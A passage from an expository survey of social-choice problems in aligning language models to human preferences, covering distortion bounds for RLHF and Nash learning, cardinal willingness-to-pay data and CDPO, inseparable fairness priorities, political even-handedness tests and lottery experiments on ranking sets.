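| RLHF and DPO | At least about η, at most a multiple of η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or have no bound |

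Nash learning does well because it wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted distribution, including the one with the highest average worth. It couldn't do that if its own average worth were far lower, so the loss is limited. At η = 5, Nash learning guarantees at least 39% of the highest average worth. Low distortion doesn't guarantee matched shares, though, since Nash learning still gives a minority nothing when there are only two responses.

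The exponential result for RLHF comes from an unusual case in which nearly all the comparisons involve a response *c* that the starting model almost never gives. The scores of *a* and *b* then depend mainly on how each does against *c*, and *b* can score higher even though *a* has a far higher average. The trained model has to stay close to the starting model, so it cannot switch to *c* and chooses *b* instead. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that the distortion arises because the compared responses differ from those the starting model usually gives. If the compared responses come from the starting model itself, RLHF with capped scores has a distortion of at most a multiple of η, which is optimal apart from a constant factor. The case against RLHF is therefore much weaker than the exponential bound suggests.

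### Linking judgements to the same person

A developer could distinguish the two x, y, z populations by asking each person whether they prefer y to x and whether they prefer y to z, and keeping each person's two answers together. Half of the second population prefers y to both x and z, which makes y their favourite, but nobody in the first population does. For a longer list, the developer can ask each person which response is best.

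Neither approach works directly for open-ended text, where nobody can read every possible response. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that a response's worth to a person is a weighted sum of its features. The weights differ from person to person but have the same overall size, and the developer can ask about any combination of features. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average worth. This doesn't contradict the distortion result, which assumes nothing about features and lets some people care far more than others.

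One comparison per person is not enough for a developer who also cares about inequality. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but many people would think the first is fairer. Ge and colleagues consider an objective that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average, which favours the first response.

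To see why this needs more data, suppose that in one population half of people want formal replies, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. In another, half want long replies, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. A developer asks everyone to choose between:

1. a long formal reply and a short informal one;
2. a short formal reply and a long informal one.

Each question splits both populations evenly. In the first population, each person chooses the formal reply both times or neither time, while in the second, each person chooses it exactly once. The developer therefore needs to know how each person answered both questions to tell whether to avoid extremes of formality or extremes of length.

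Ge and colleagues prove that two linked comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences under their assumptions. One graded comparison, which asks whether a preference is stronger than some threshold, also identifies it for almost every threshold. In the example, half of the first population would strongly prefer a formal reply to an informal one of the same length, but nobody in the second would. Halpern and colleagues mention other sources of information, such as which of three responses people think is best or how long they take to decide.

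Many preference datasets don't record who made each judgement. Keeping anonymous identifiers would be an easy improvement, but they only help if the training method uses them. Gölz and colleagues show that if a method never gives more than an even share of probability to a response that loses to every other, their lower bound applies however many comparisons each person makes. RLHF and Nash learning both meet this condition.

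### When the model knows who is asking

Mixing responses makes most sense when a model has no information that distinguishes one user from another. If half of users value only x and half value only z, any fixed mix of the two satisfies people half the time on average. A model with information about which group each user belongs to can satisfy everyone.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a model of this kind from one comparison per person. The developer names the groups in advance, using information such as a user's settings, and the groups may overlap. With enough data, the method gives every group the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. It does better for groups whose members share a favourite, where the distortion can approach 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees,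 the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This is an improvement for coffee, but it may not be for political questions because, as Halpern and colleagues note, personalised answers can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

### Covering every view in one answer

A model can also describe several views in each answer. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train small models to do it. Their data pair descriptions of social situations with at least five distinct views on each, mostly written by a language model and then reviewed by people. The trained model lists the views it finds and then summarises them for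 the reader. Its reward has three parts:

- coverage, the share of the reference views that appear in the list;
- uniqueness, the share of the listed views that are distinct from one another;
- a small bonus for following the required format.

A separate model measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. It matches each listed view to at most one reference view, so three versions of the same view don't count as covering three reference views.

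Suppose there are five reference views and an answer lists four views, all of which match reference views, but two of them say the same thing. Coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 3/4. If the model adds a distinct view that nobody holds, coverage stays at 3/5 and uniqueness rises to 4/5. The reward therefore does little to discourage invented views.

Fu and colleagues used another model to judge how well answers expressed the reference views. Their trained version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 46.7 on average, compared with 27.2 for the original model when the prompt explicitly asked for several views. It also did better than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The trained model's score fell from 54.6 on questions with five reference views to 42.3 on those with ten.

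Coverage counts a view held by 2% of people as much as one held by 60%, so nobody needs to know the population shares. Someone still has to list the views that should be included, and votes between responses don't provide that list. Coverage also scores each answer separately, so a model isn't penalised for giving the same balanced answer every time. It only works when one answer can contain several views, as an essay on a moral question can, so it doesn't suit a parent's request for one party game.

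## Choosing one model for many prompts

A developer usually releases one model to answer every prompt, and training that improves it on some prompts can make it worse on others. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A corrects a dangerous mistake in a medical answer, which is worth 100, while model B makes small improvements in style to two other answers, worth 0.2 each. B has the better answer on two of the three prompts, but A is better overall, by 100 to 0.4. Even if everyone agrees which answer is better on each prompt, those judgements don't show which model to release.

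### Preferences over models and over responses

Whitfill and Slocum start from a preference over whole models, which they take to be the developer's. They assume this preference is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies mixture independence, the conditions behind expected utility. The preference over responses follows from the preference over models. Response y is a better answer to a prompt than z if switching a model's answer from z to y improves the model, whatever the model does on other prompts.

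Under these conditions, a model's value is a sum of scores:

value of π = sum over prompts x and responses y of π(y given x) × r(x, y).

We can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any comparison between models, because every model has to answer every prompt. We can also multiply all the scores by the same positive number. But doubling the scores on medical prompts alone could change which model is best, even though the order of the responses to each prompt would stay the same.

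The scores must also reflect how often users send each prompt. If 100 and 0.2 are the values of a single use, B is the better model when each style prompt is more than 250 times as common as the medical one.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons between responses can always find the most preferred feasible model. Feasible models are those that training can reach, given the network's size and how far it may move from the starting model. To prove this, they construct two preferences that produce identical data.

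1. Take two feasible models that differ on only two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1 and the second is better on prompt 2.
2. Take two developers who agree about which response is better on every prompt. One cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second.
3. Both developers give the same verdicts on every pair of responses, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both.
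4. That model is the wrong choice for one of them.

This argument depends on a trade-off between prompts. If one feasible model gives the best response to every prompt, item judgements are enough to identify it. To see whether trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but by the end the loss had risen on 27% of the examples. A better training run might have avoided these increases.

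Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* how large the resulting loss can be. They treat prompts as voters and a model's general strategies for answering as candidates. In the following version of their example, which uses illustrative scores, the model can't tell the three prompts apart and has to use one strategy for all of them.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
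|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The third strategy has the highest total but is not the best on any prompt. The first wins four of its six comparisons and the third wins only three, so RLHF with no penalty would choose the first. Zhao and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited and error-free comparisons, the best feasible model can beat the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They assume there are far more prompts than strategies, and too many prompts for the model to recognise the ideal strategy for each.

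Checking one's own work may be a strategy of the third kind, since it wastes time on easy problems but corrects some answers to hard ones. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Pro, in place of a human annotator, compare pairs of correct answers to 50 reasoning questions. It usually preferred the answer that did not go back over earlier steps.

### Can choice frequencies show what is at stake?

The theorem assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. Real people sometimes choose the other one, and they do so more often when the two are close in quality, so the frequency of their choices contains some information about the size of the gap. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes a method that repeatedly compares new outputs with one fixed output and converts the share of wins into a score gap. If the developer knows the formula that links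 gaps to choice probabilities, and its slope never gets too close to zero, the method finds a nearly optimal model with little or no more training than if the developer could see the scores.

This is a serious reply to the theorem because Bradley-Terry scores have the same unit on every prompt. A 73% win share means a score gap of 1 whether the prompt is about medicine or party games. Error-free verdicts don't provide this common unit.

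There is good evidence that people choose more consistently when the difference between the options is larger. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, call this one of the most robust facts in psychology, and it holds even for matters of taste such as favourite colours. But they also stress that we can't infer anything about preferences from choice frequencies without assumptions about the noise, which nobody can check directly because utility is not observable.

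The reply works only if a given win share corresponds to the same gap in worth on every prompt. The earlier example of a spelling error and dangerous medical advice suggests that it doesn't. How often annotators choose one response over another depends on how easy the difference is to see as well as on how much it matters. A subtle medical error could even produce a smaller estimated gap than a misspelled word, because more annotators would miss it.

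Wang, Liu and Jin prove that it can be impossible to identify the best model if the formula is unknown, or if people always choose the same response from a given pair. Sometimes even knowing the formula is not enough. Zhao and colleagues consider people who choose each response with a probability equal to its worth divided by the total worth of the pair. Responses worth 0.8 and 0.4 split the choices two to one, and so do responses worth 0.02 and 0.01. This is still a Bradley-Terry model, but its scores are the logarithms of the responses' worth.

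Even when Bradley-Terry scores track worth, large gaps are hard to measure. With a gap of 10, people choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, and with a gap of 100 they effectively never do. To tell the two gaps apart, a developer would have to collect an enormous number of comparisons, or find responses that score in between and add up the smaller gaps.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

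Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response rather than the worse one. Five labellers gave amounts for more than 25,000 cases, each with a prompt and two responses, taken from Anthropic's preference data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, is public. The labellers reported that naming an amount made each case take only about 6–10% longer.

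To train a reward model on these data, a developer minimises

sum over cases of (r(x, y) − r(x, z) − w)²,

where w is the amount a labeller would pay to get y instead of z. Cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO) applies the same loss without a reward model, using DPO's log-ratios, multiplied by the weight of the KL penalty, as the scores. Its loss is like IPO's, except that the target gap is the payment instead of a fixed number.

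At the start of training, all the log-ratios are zero. DPO then weights every pair equally, while CDPO weights each pair in proportion to the payment, so an improvement worth 100 gets 500 times as much weight as one worth 0.2.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that payments are enough to find the most preferred feasible model if they cover every prompt and every pair of responses. The proof assumes that money has constant value, so a payment equals the difference between two scores. The regression then recovers the scores up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect the choice of model, and the feasible model with the highest average score is the most preferred.

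### How good is the evidence?

The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which whole model they preferred. Each training method chose how to mix the two models, and its choice counted as correct if it gave more weight to a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other. CDPO was correct in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was correct 92% of the time and DPO 33%. So ordinal verdicts were usually enough here, but payments helped when they were not. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that they piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which makes the size of CDPO's advantage less certain.

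They also compared how well the two methods predicted payments on cases left out of training. CDPO's mean squared error was 55.92% lower than that of the scores implied by DPO. But DPO was trained without the payments, while CDPO was trained to minimise this error. If the payments were pure noise, and DPO's predictions varied as much as the payments but were unrelated to them, a model that always predicted the average payment would have half of DPO's error without having learned anything about preferences. That constant prediction would have been a more informative baseline.

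Next, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on CardinalPrefs with each method. In the first five rows of the table, a model is correct if its implied score is higher for the response the labeller preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each improvement was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO (%) | CDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51.1 | 51.6 |
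| Correct, weighted by payment | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Correct, weighted by importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Correct on substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Correct on style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

CDPO does better on important cases and worse on style, which fits the theory. But both models are close to guessing on the unweighted measure, and the results depend heavily on the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, CDPO was correct 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With a stronger one, both were correct only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing and casts some doubt on the measurements.

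On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, CDPO won only two more comparisons per hundred than DPO, a relative increase of about 55%. Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error. Win rate is also a poor measure of whether a model gets the most important answers right.

CDPO and DPO differ in their loss as well as their data, since DPO doesn't use a squared loss. Training IPO on the same cases would have shown how much of the gain came from the payments. In a separate experiment with simulated preferences, CDPO achieved an average reward 50% higher than DPO's, but it learned from exact score differences with no human error.

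### Problems with payments

The labellers in CardinalPrefs stated payments but never made them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that stated and real payments are not very different. Exaggeration could change which model is best if labellers exaggerated more on some topics than on others, but not if everyone exaggerated by the same factor, because that would multiply all the scores by one number.

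Other studies give mixed evidence about hypothetical bids. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models, then ranked them, rated them and bid for a weekly subscription to each. On average, bids and ratings put the models in the same order. Within one type of conversation, a person's bids and ratings put the same model first 72.3% of the time. People's ratings agreed with their own rankings about as often (68.8%), so the bids don't seem unusually noisy. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) found no significant link between 117 people's judgements of how well written a model's answers were and their bids for access to it. Those bids were also hypothetical, which Karim warns may have hidden a real effect.

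Bids also can't reveal problems that people fail to notice. A labeller who doesn't recognise dangerous medical advice will not pay to have it corrected. Participants in PRISM-X gave higher ratings to more sycophantic models, even after adjusting for response length.

Money is worth different amounts to different people, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation. Suppose one labeller offers $1 and $3 for two improvements, and another offers $10 and $30 for two others. After the adjustment, their payments are identical. This is right if the second labeller is simply richer, but wrong if that labeller was given medical questions, where improvements may be worth more. Only one person labelled each case in the training data, so the payments alone can't distinguish these explanations. The dataset also combines amounts in money with amounts that some labellers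 gave relative to a reference improvement.

The theorem about payments concerns one developer's preference, but the data come from five hired labellers. On a small set of shared cases, their labels agreed only about 67% of the time. When people disagree, payments avoid the distortion of pooled verdicts only if they put everyone's preferences on a common scale.

Finally, the additive formula assumes that the best answer to one prompt doesn't depend on the answers to others. It therefore can't represent some preferences, such as wanting a model to treat similar people alike. More accurate payments for single improvements would not fix that.

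Replacing the labellers with a language model would add the problem of inconsistent answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes a consistency check that also assumes money has constant value. If a model would pay $8 for one item and $5 for another, it should value the first at $3 more when asked to compare them at equal prices. As the title indicates, the models' answers fail this check.

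### Other ways to measure strength

People can give cardinal information without stating numbers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) ranks comparisons by how strong the preference seems, then trains a reward model to put larger gaps between scores when the preference is stronger. Under some reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine the scores, apart from their zero point and unit. A developer could therefore ask whether correcting the medical answer matters more than improving another answer's style, which is easier than putting a number on either.

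They tested three measures of preference strength on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores the better response higher. Using agreement among four annotators improved the result by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Using annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" improved it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show, however, that response times can in theory reveal preferences without assumptions about the shape of the noise.

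RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model picks the right response, not whether it ranks mistakes by importance. So the fact that agreement worked best there doesn't contradict the case against using it to measure importance. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, similarly points out that scores based on pairwise agreement ignore the strength of a preference.

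Graded verdicts such as "slightly better" and "much better" are another option, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a framework for training reward models on them. The labels only rank the grades, so someone still has to decide how far apart they are. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces them equally by default, so a preference of strength 3 counts three times as much as one of strength 1.

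A developer may not need cardinal feedback on everything. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a small number of cardinal questions can limit the loss to a constant factor. The number of questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Annotators could, for example, flag only the especially bad responses.

Choosing training data also requires knowing how responses to different prompts compare. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses reward models to select the highest-scoring responses from a pool that covers many prompts. In one set of experiments, the reward model that was best at ranking responses to the same prompt selected a worse set than one trained to match each prompt's average rating. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt never changes which model is best, but it can change which responses get into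 the training set, because responses to different prompts are ranked together.

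## Fairness requirements that span many decisions

Many ideas about fairness don't fit the additive formula in the last section. Someone who wants two people to get equal shares can't say who should get the next item without knowing who gets the others. Flanigan and Si prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) that some such requirements can't be inferred from judgements of single decisions, even with unlimited data.

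### Priorities over whole decision rules

A decision rule assigns one output to every input. A system that allocates kidneys is a decision rule, and so is a language model that always gives the same response to the same prompt. Flanigan and Si suppose that a person has several priorities. Each priority ranks whole decision rules by a utility, u, and has a weight that reflects its importance. For example, if a runaway trolley must hit one of two groups of people, someone might want the rule to spare the larger group but also to spare their own family.

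To connect priorities to ordinary comparisons, Flanigan and Si change one output and hold the rest fixed. Take any decision rule F as the background, and ask whether output y or z is better at input x. Let F(x→y) be the rule that gives y at x and agrees with F everywhere else. The gap in favour of y is then

u(F(x→y)) − u(F(x→z)).

A priority is perfectly separable if this gap is the same for every background. For example, the priority of sparing the larger group is perfectly separable if its utility is the share of cases in which the rule spares the larger group, because each case then counts the same whatever happens in the others. A priority is inseparable if the gap favours y for some backgrounds and z for others.

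People who answer a comparison usually don't know the background. Flanigan and Si model their answers in three steps:

1. For each priority, the person combines the gaps for all possible backgrounds into one number, such as the average or the maximum.
2. The person weights these numbers and adds up the evidence for y and the evidence for z separately.
3. If the person has to choose, the probability of choosing y rises with the difference between the two totals.

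### What score-based models assume

Flanigan and Si prove that score-based choice models, including Bradley-Terry, are exactly the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and nobody is ever undecided.

Suppose first that we have a score for each output at each input. We can define a single priority under which a decision rule's value is the sum of its outputs' scores. Changing one output has the same effect on this sum whatever the other outputs are, so the priority is perfectly separable. It also produces the same choice probabilities as the scores.

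If the priorities are perfectly separable, we can pick any decision rule as a reference. To score an output, we change the reference rule to give that output at the relevant input, then take the weighted total of the priorities' utilities. The differences between these scores match the differences in evidence, so the choices are again the same.

The scores also identify the best decision rule. We can turn the reference rule into any other by changing one output at a time, and each change adds the same amount to the rule's value regardless of the other changes. The value of a rule is therefore the sum of its scores plus a constant. So a developer who fits a reward model to comparisons is assuming separability, perhaps without realising it.

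### Two goods and two recipients

Suppose a system must allocate two equally valuable goods between recipients a and b. There are four possible decision rules. Under a priority for equal sharing, a rule has value 1 if each recipient gets one good and value 0 if one recipient gets both.

| Who gets the second good | Value if a gets the first | Value if b gets the first | Gap in favour of a |
|---|---|---|---|
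| a | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Equal sharing favours a for the first good exactly when b gets the second. Half of the possible backgrounds give the second good to a and half give it to b, so the preferences for a and b cancel out. The same is true for the second good. Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable if, in every comparison, half of the backgrounds favour one output and half favour the other by the same amount.

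Now suppose a belongs to the person's family and b doesn't. The person gives a weight of 90% to equal sharing and 10% to a family priority, whose utility is the share of goods that go to a.

| Decision rule | Equal sharing | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to a | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both goods to b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the person answers questions about one good at a time, equal sharing cancels out and only the family priority affects the choice. So the person tends to choose a both times, and a learner that fits scores to the answers will give both goods to a. The person values that rule at 0.10 and an even split at 0.95. The mistake gets worse the more the person cares about equal sharing.

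### Why the priority leaves no trace

The theorem covers any number of perfectly inseparable priorities. If we remove them from someone's priorities and rescale the other weights to sum to one, all of that person's local comparisons stay the same. The two goods illustrate the proof.

1. The gaps for choosing a over b are +1 and −1. For choosing b over a they are −1 and +1, which are the same numbers in a different order.
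2. Flanigan and Si assume that the order doesn't matter when the person combines the gaps. Equal sharing therefore produces the same number in both directions (0 if the person averages the gaps, 1 if they take the largest).
3. It adds the same amount to the evidence for a and the evidence for b, so the difference between them stays the same.
4. The other priorities have less weight than they would have alone, which shrinks every difference by the same factor. This makes the person's answers noisier, but a learner that doesn't know how noisy the person is can't detect the change.

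Unlimited data would give the learner the exact probability of each answer, but these probabilities fit both versions of the person. Knowing the formula for equal sharing in advance doesn't help, because its weight could still be any number at least zero and less than one.

The last step matters. Suppose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in evidence multiplied by 10. Someone who cares only about family would choose *a* about 99% of the time, and the person in the example about 62%. A learner that somehow had the multiplier could infer that family wasn't the person's only concern.

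### Partly inseparable priorities

Exact cancellation depends on symmetry, which a small change to the example breaks. Suppose the person cares only that a gets 55% of the goods and b gets 45%, and has utility −2 × (a's share − 0.55)². The utility is then −0.005 for an even split, −0.405 if both goods go to a, and −0.605 if both go to b.

If b gets the other good, choosing a for this one is better by 0.6. If a gets the other good, choosing b is better by 0.4. Someone who averages over the two backgrounds will favour a by 0.1 for each good. A score-based learner can fit these answers perfectly with a model in which the person wants a to have both goods. More data would only strengthen this conclusion, even though an even split is the best available rule.

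Flanigan and Si prove that concern for the worst-off recipient is inseparable at every comparison when there are at least three recipients and any two of them may compete for any good. Inseparable priorities can also hide or reverse the effects of separable ones, or produce cycles that no scores can fit. So people whose answers look inconsistent may have consistent views about the system as a whole.

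### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes that people treat all backgrounds alike, including absurd ones, but real people probably imagine a plausible system. If they think b has a 70% chance of getting the other good, and weight the backgrounds accordingly, equal sharing favours a by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The priority now affects their judgements, but a score-based learner will wrongly treat it as a preference for a.

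Someone who sees both questions might also coordinate their answers, choosing a for the first good and b for the second, and ordinary scores would then reproduce an even split. This is less likely to work when a developer pools answers from many people. If half choose a then b, and half choose b then a, both comparisons are tied again.

Flanigan and Si consider only deterministic rules, whereas language models usually sample their responses. Suppose the system allocates the other good by a coin flip. Someone who cares about expected shares would rather flip a coin for this good too than give it to a for certain. Offering a coin flip as a third option could therefore reveal this concern, which comparing a with b cannot. The third option wouldn't help if the person cared about who actually ends up with what, because the chance of an even split is one half either way.

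### Telling people what the system does elsewhere

A developer could ask who should get the first good if b gets the second, and then who should get it if a gets the second. The person in the example would answer a to the first question and b to the second, while someone who cared only about family would answer a both times. Stating the background restores the missing information here because each question then compares two whole decision rules.

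This is much harder with many decisions. With 20 goods, each comparison has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible backgrounds. A summary such as "a gets 7 of the other 19 goods" may be enough, but the developer can't choose the right summary without some idea of what the person cares about.

People's answers can also go out of date as the system changes. Suppose the current system gives both goods to a, and the developer tells people so. For each good, someone who wants equal shares will say that b should get it instead. If the developer acts on both answers at once, the new system will give both goods to b, which is no fairer. Changing one allocation and then asking again would work, but training usually adjusts a model's responses to many prompts together.

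### When people can't decide

In the full model, people may also be undecided, either because they are indifferent or because they are conflicted. They are indifferent if the total evidence on both sides is below some threshold, as when the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. They are conflicted if the total is above the threshold but the difference between the sides is too small a fraction of the total, as might happen with their mother on one track and 1,000 people on the other.

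Indecision seems common in hard cases. Flanigan and Si found signs of it in 18 of the 20 interviews they analysed from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), in which each participant chose three times which of two patients should get a kidney. But the interviewers had chosen comparisons they expected to be difficult, and the signs included phrases such as "I guess", which may only be habits of speech.

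They then ran simulations with five separable priorities. When undecided people had to choose and favoured the candidate most like themselves, the learned rule lost 2.6% of the available utility on average and 39% in the worst case. Letting people report indecision also made learning faster. The table gives the error in the learned weights after 100 questions, with moderate thresholds for indecision. The largest possible error is 2.

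| Response to indecision | Error |
|---|---|
| People report it and the learner uses the reports | 0.014 |
| People always choose, as the learner's model assumes | 0.16 |
| The learner discards undecided answers | 0.34 |

Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference added almost nothing. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision just to avoid the effort of choosing, so these simulations may be too favourable.

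Reports of indecision might even reveal an inseparable priority, because the no-trace theorem assumes that people always choose. If the person in the two-goods example takes the largest gap for each priority, the evidence is 0.95 for a and 0.90 for b. They may well report conflict. Someone who cared only about family would have evidence of 0.5 for a and none for b. Flanigan and Si don't test this, because they study indecision only with separable priorities.

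A developer who used language models as annotators could lose this information. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely expressed indecision about kidney allocation, even when they could choose a coin flip. Training on a small number of human decisions made models express more indecision but did not fully reproduce the human pattern.

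### Asking for priorities directly

Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning each description into a formula, and using comparisons to estimate the weights. The learner would also ask people to explain their answers. It would then add any new priorities that came up and reinterpret the earlier answers. They call this priority-aware learning and leave testing it to future work.

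It would solve the problem with the 55% target, because a learner that knew the formula would expect the lean towards a and still choose an even split. It wouldn't by itself solve the equal-sharing problem, because the weight on equal sharing would still not affect local comparisons. To learn about that weight, the developer could ask whether the person would rather give both goods to a or one to each recipient. If equal sharing and family are the only priorities, someone who prefers one each must give equal sharing more than a third of the weight.

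Turning words into formulas is likely to be difficult. "Spare the larger group" could mean sparing it as often as possible, or it could be a strict requirement that a single exception violates. The two readings can rank imperfect rules very differently.

A developer can also impose a fairness requirement without inferring it from comparisons. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utilities add up across decisions, then maximise total welfare subject to limits on how much harm the model as a whole does to any individual or group. Comparisons can supply the utilities, but somebody has to choose the limits.

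### Treating political parties alike

Suppose one prompt asks for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and another asks for one defending the Republicans'. Each essay can be detailed or brief. An annotator who wants equal treatment will accept two detailed essays or two brief ones, so which essay is better for the first prompt depends on which is chosen for the second. As with the two goods, judgements of single responses don't reveal the preference for equal treatment. If the annotator also slightly prefers detailed essays for their own party and brief ones for the other, a reward model will learn only that slight preference.

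Ordinary training may still lead the model to treat the parties alike by accident. If annotators prefer detailed answers to both prompts, the model will write two detailed essays. The problem arises when annotators' other preferences make the two answers differ.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give a similar example involving religion. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead. They argue that such choices can each be defensible and still form a pattern of bias visible only across responses.

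Some tests of political bias therefore grade responses in pairs. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts. A model gets a low score for even-handedness if it defends one side in three detailed paragraphs and the other in bullet points. *Clash of Languages* (2026) also shows a judge both conversations before the judge rules on even-handedness. *Polistemics* (2026) scores answers separately for each party and measures the gap between the highest and lowest scores. That gap averaged 4.7 percentage points for a GPT model and 11.9 for a Qwen model.

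Training on one response at a time can still help if someone first decides what a balanced response looks like. Phan and colleagues had a language model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning response on each topic. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small language model, to give helpful responses midway between the two, and rewarded direct help on other prompts. Its score on Anthropic's pairs rose from 82% to 98%. Fixing the two reference responses in advance makes the reward separable, because a judge can score each new response without seeing any others. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference responses are lopsided, the trained model will be too.

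## How people rank sets when asked

A developer who uses a lifting rule to predict which set of responses people prefer needs a rule that matches their preferences. Experiments can test this by asking people to choose between sets. When chance picks one item from a set, most people's choices satisfy dominance but violate independence. These choices also depend on how far apart the items are, which rules based only on order don't account for.

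### Lotteries with unknown odds

In *Min and Max induced rankings*, Vrijdags (2013) ran two online experiments in which people chose between sets of money prizes. Each set stood for a container of 100 tickets, and participants would win the amount on one ticket drawn at random. For the set {28, 17}, every ticket was worth either €28 or €17, but participants did not know how many of each there were. The first experiment had 101 participants and 55 pairs of sets, and the second had 131 participants and 33 pairs. Most participants were students in Ghent, and ten of them would play one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

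Money makes the test simple because everybody ranks the single items the same way. If someone's choices between sets contradict a lifting rule, an unusual ranking of the items can't be the cause.

Participants faced each pair twice, so Vrijdags could separate preferences from errors. Her model assumes that each person has a fixed preference and reports the wrong one with probability e, and so gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). Choosing between {29, 3} and {28, 27, 2}, 29 of the 101 participants changed their answer, which implies an error rate of about 18%. 60 participants chose {28, 27, 2} both times, and 12 chose {29, 3} both times. After correcting for errors, she estimates that 86.5% truly preferred {28, 27, 2}. The other percentages from these lottery experiments are corrected in the same way, unless they are counts of people.

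### Which rule fits best

The table shows which set each rule favours in the three choices that separate the main rules. "Worst first" covers every rule that starts with the worst members of a set, including maximin, min-max and leximin, and "best first" covers rules that start with the best members. The average and the win rate are calculated as if all the amounts in a set were equally likely.

| Choice | Worst first | Best first | Average | Win rate | Most people |
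|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {6, 5} or {7, 1} | {6, 5} | {7, 1} | {6, 5} | Tie | {6, 5} (97%) |
| {25, 20} or {21} | {21} | {25, 20} | {25, 20} | Tie | {25, 20} (95%) |
| {29, 3} or {28, 27, 2} | {29, 3} | {29, 3} | {28, 27, 2} | {29, 3} | {28, 27, 2} (86.5%) |

Across all three choices, Vrijdags estimates that 82.1% of people had the preferences that averaging predicts. Only 3.8% fitted the worst-first rules and 2.3% the best-first rules. She points out that people might instead compare the share of high amounts in each set, which would also fit these results.

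The third choice, between {29, 3} and {28, 27, 2}, is the most informative. The best and worst members of {29, 3} are both better than those of {28, 27, 2}, so any transitive ranking that satisfies dominance and independence must put {29, 3} first. It also has the better prize in four of the six equally likely pairings, so someone who wanted to minimise the chance of regret would choose it. But most people chose {28, 27, 2}, presumably because it has two good prizes and only one bad one.

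### Which conditions people violate

Vrijdags then tested the conditions behind the rules one by one.

| Condition | Choices that violate it | People who violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | {28, 17, 13} over {28, 17}, or {28, 17} over {37, 28, 17} | 3% |
| Responsiveness, for pairs | {27, 3} over {29, 3} | 0% |
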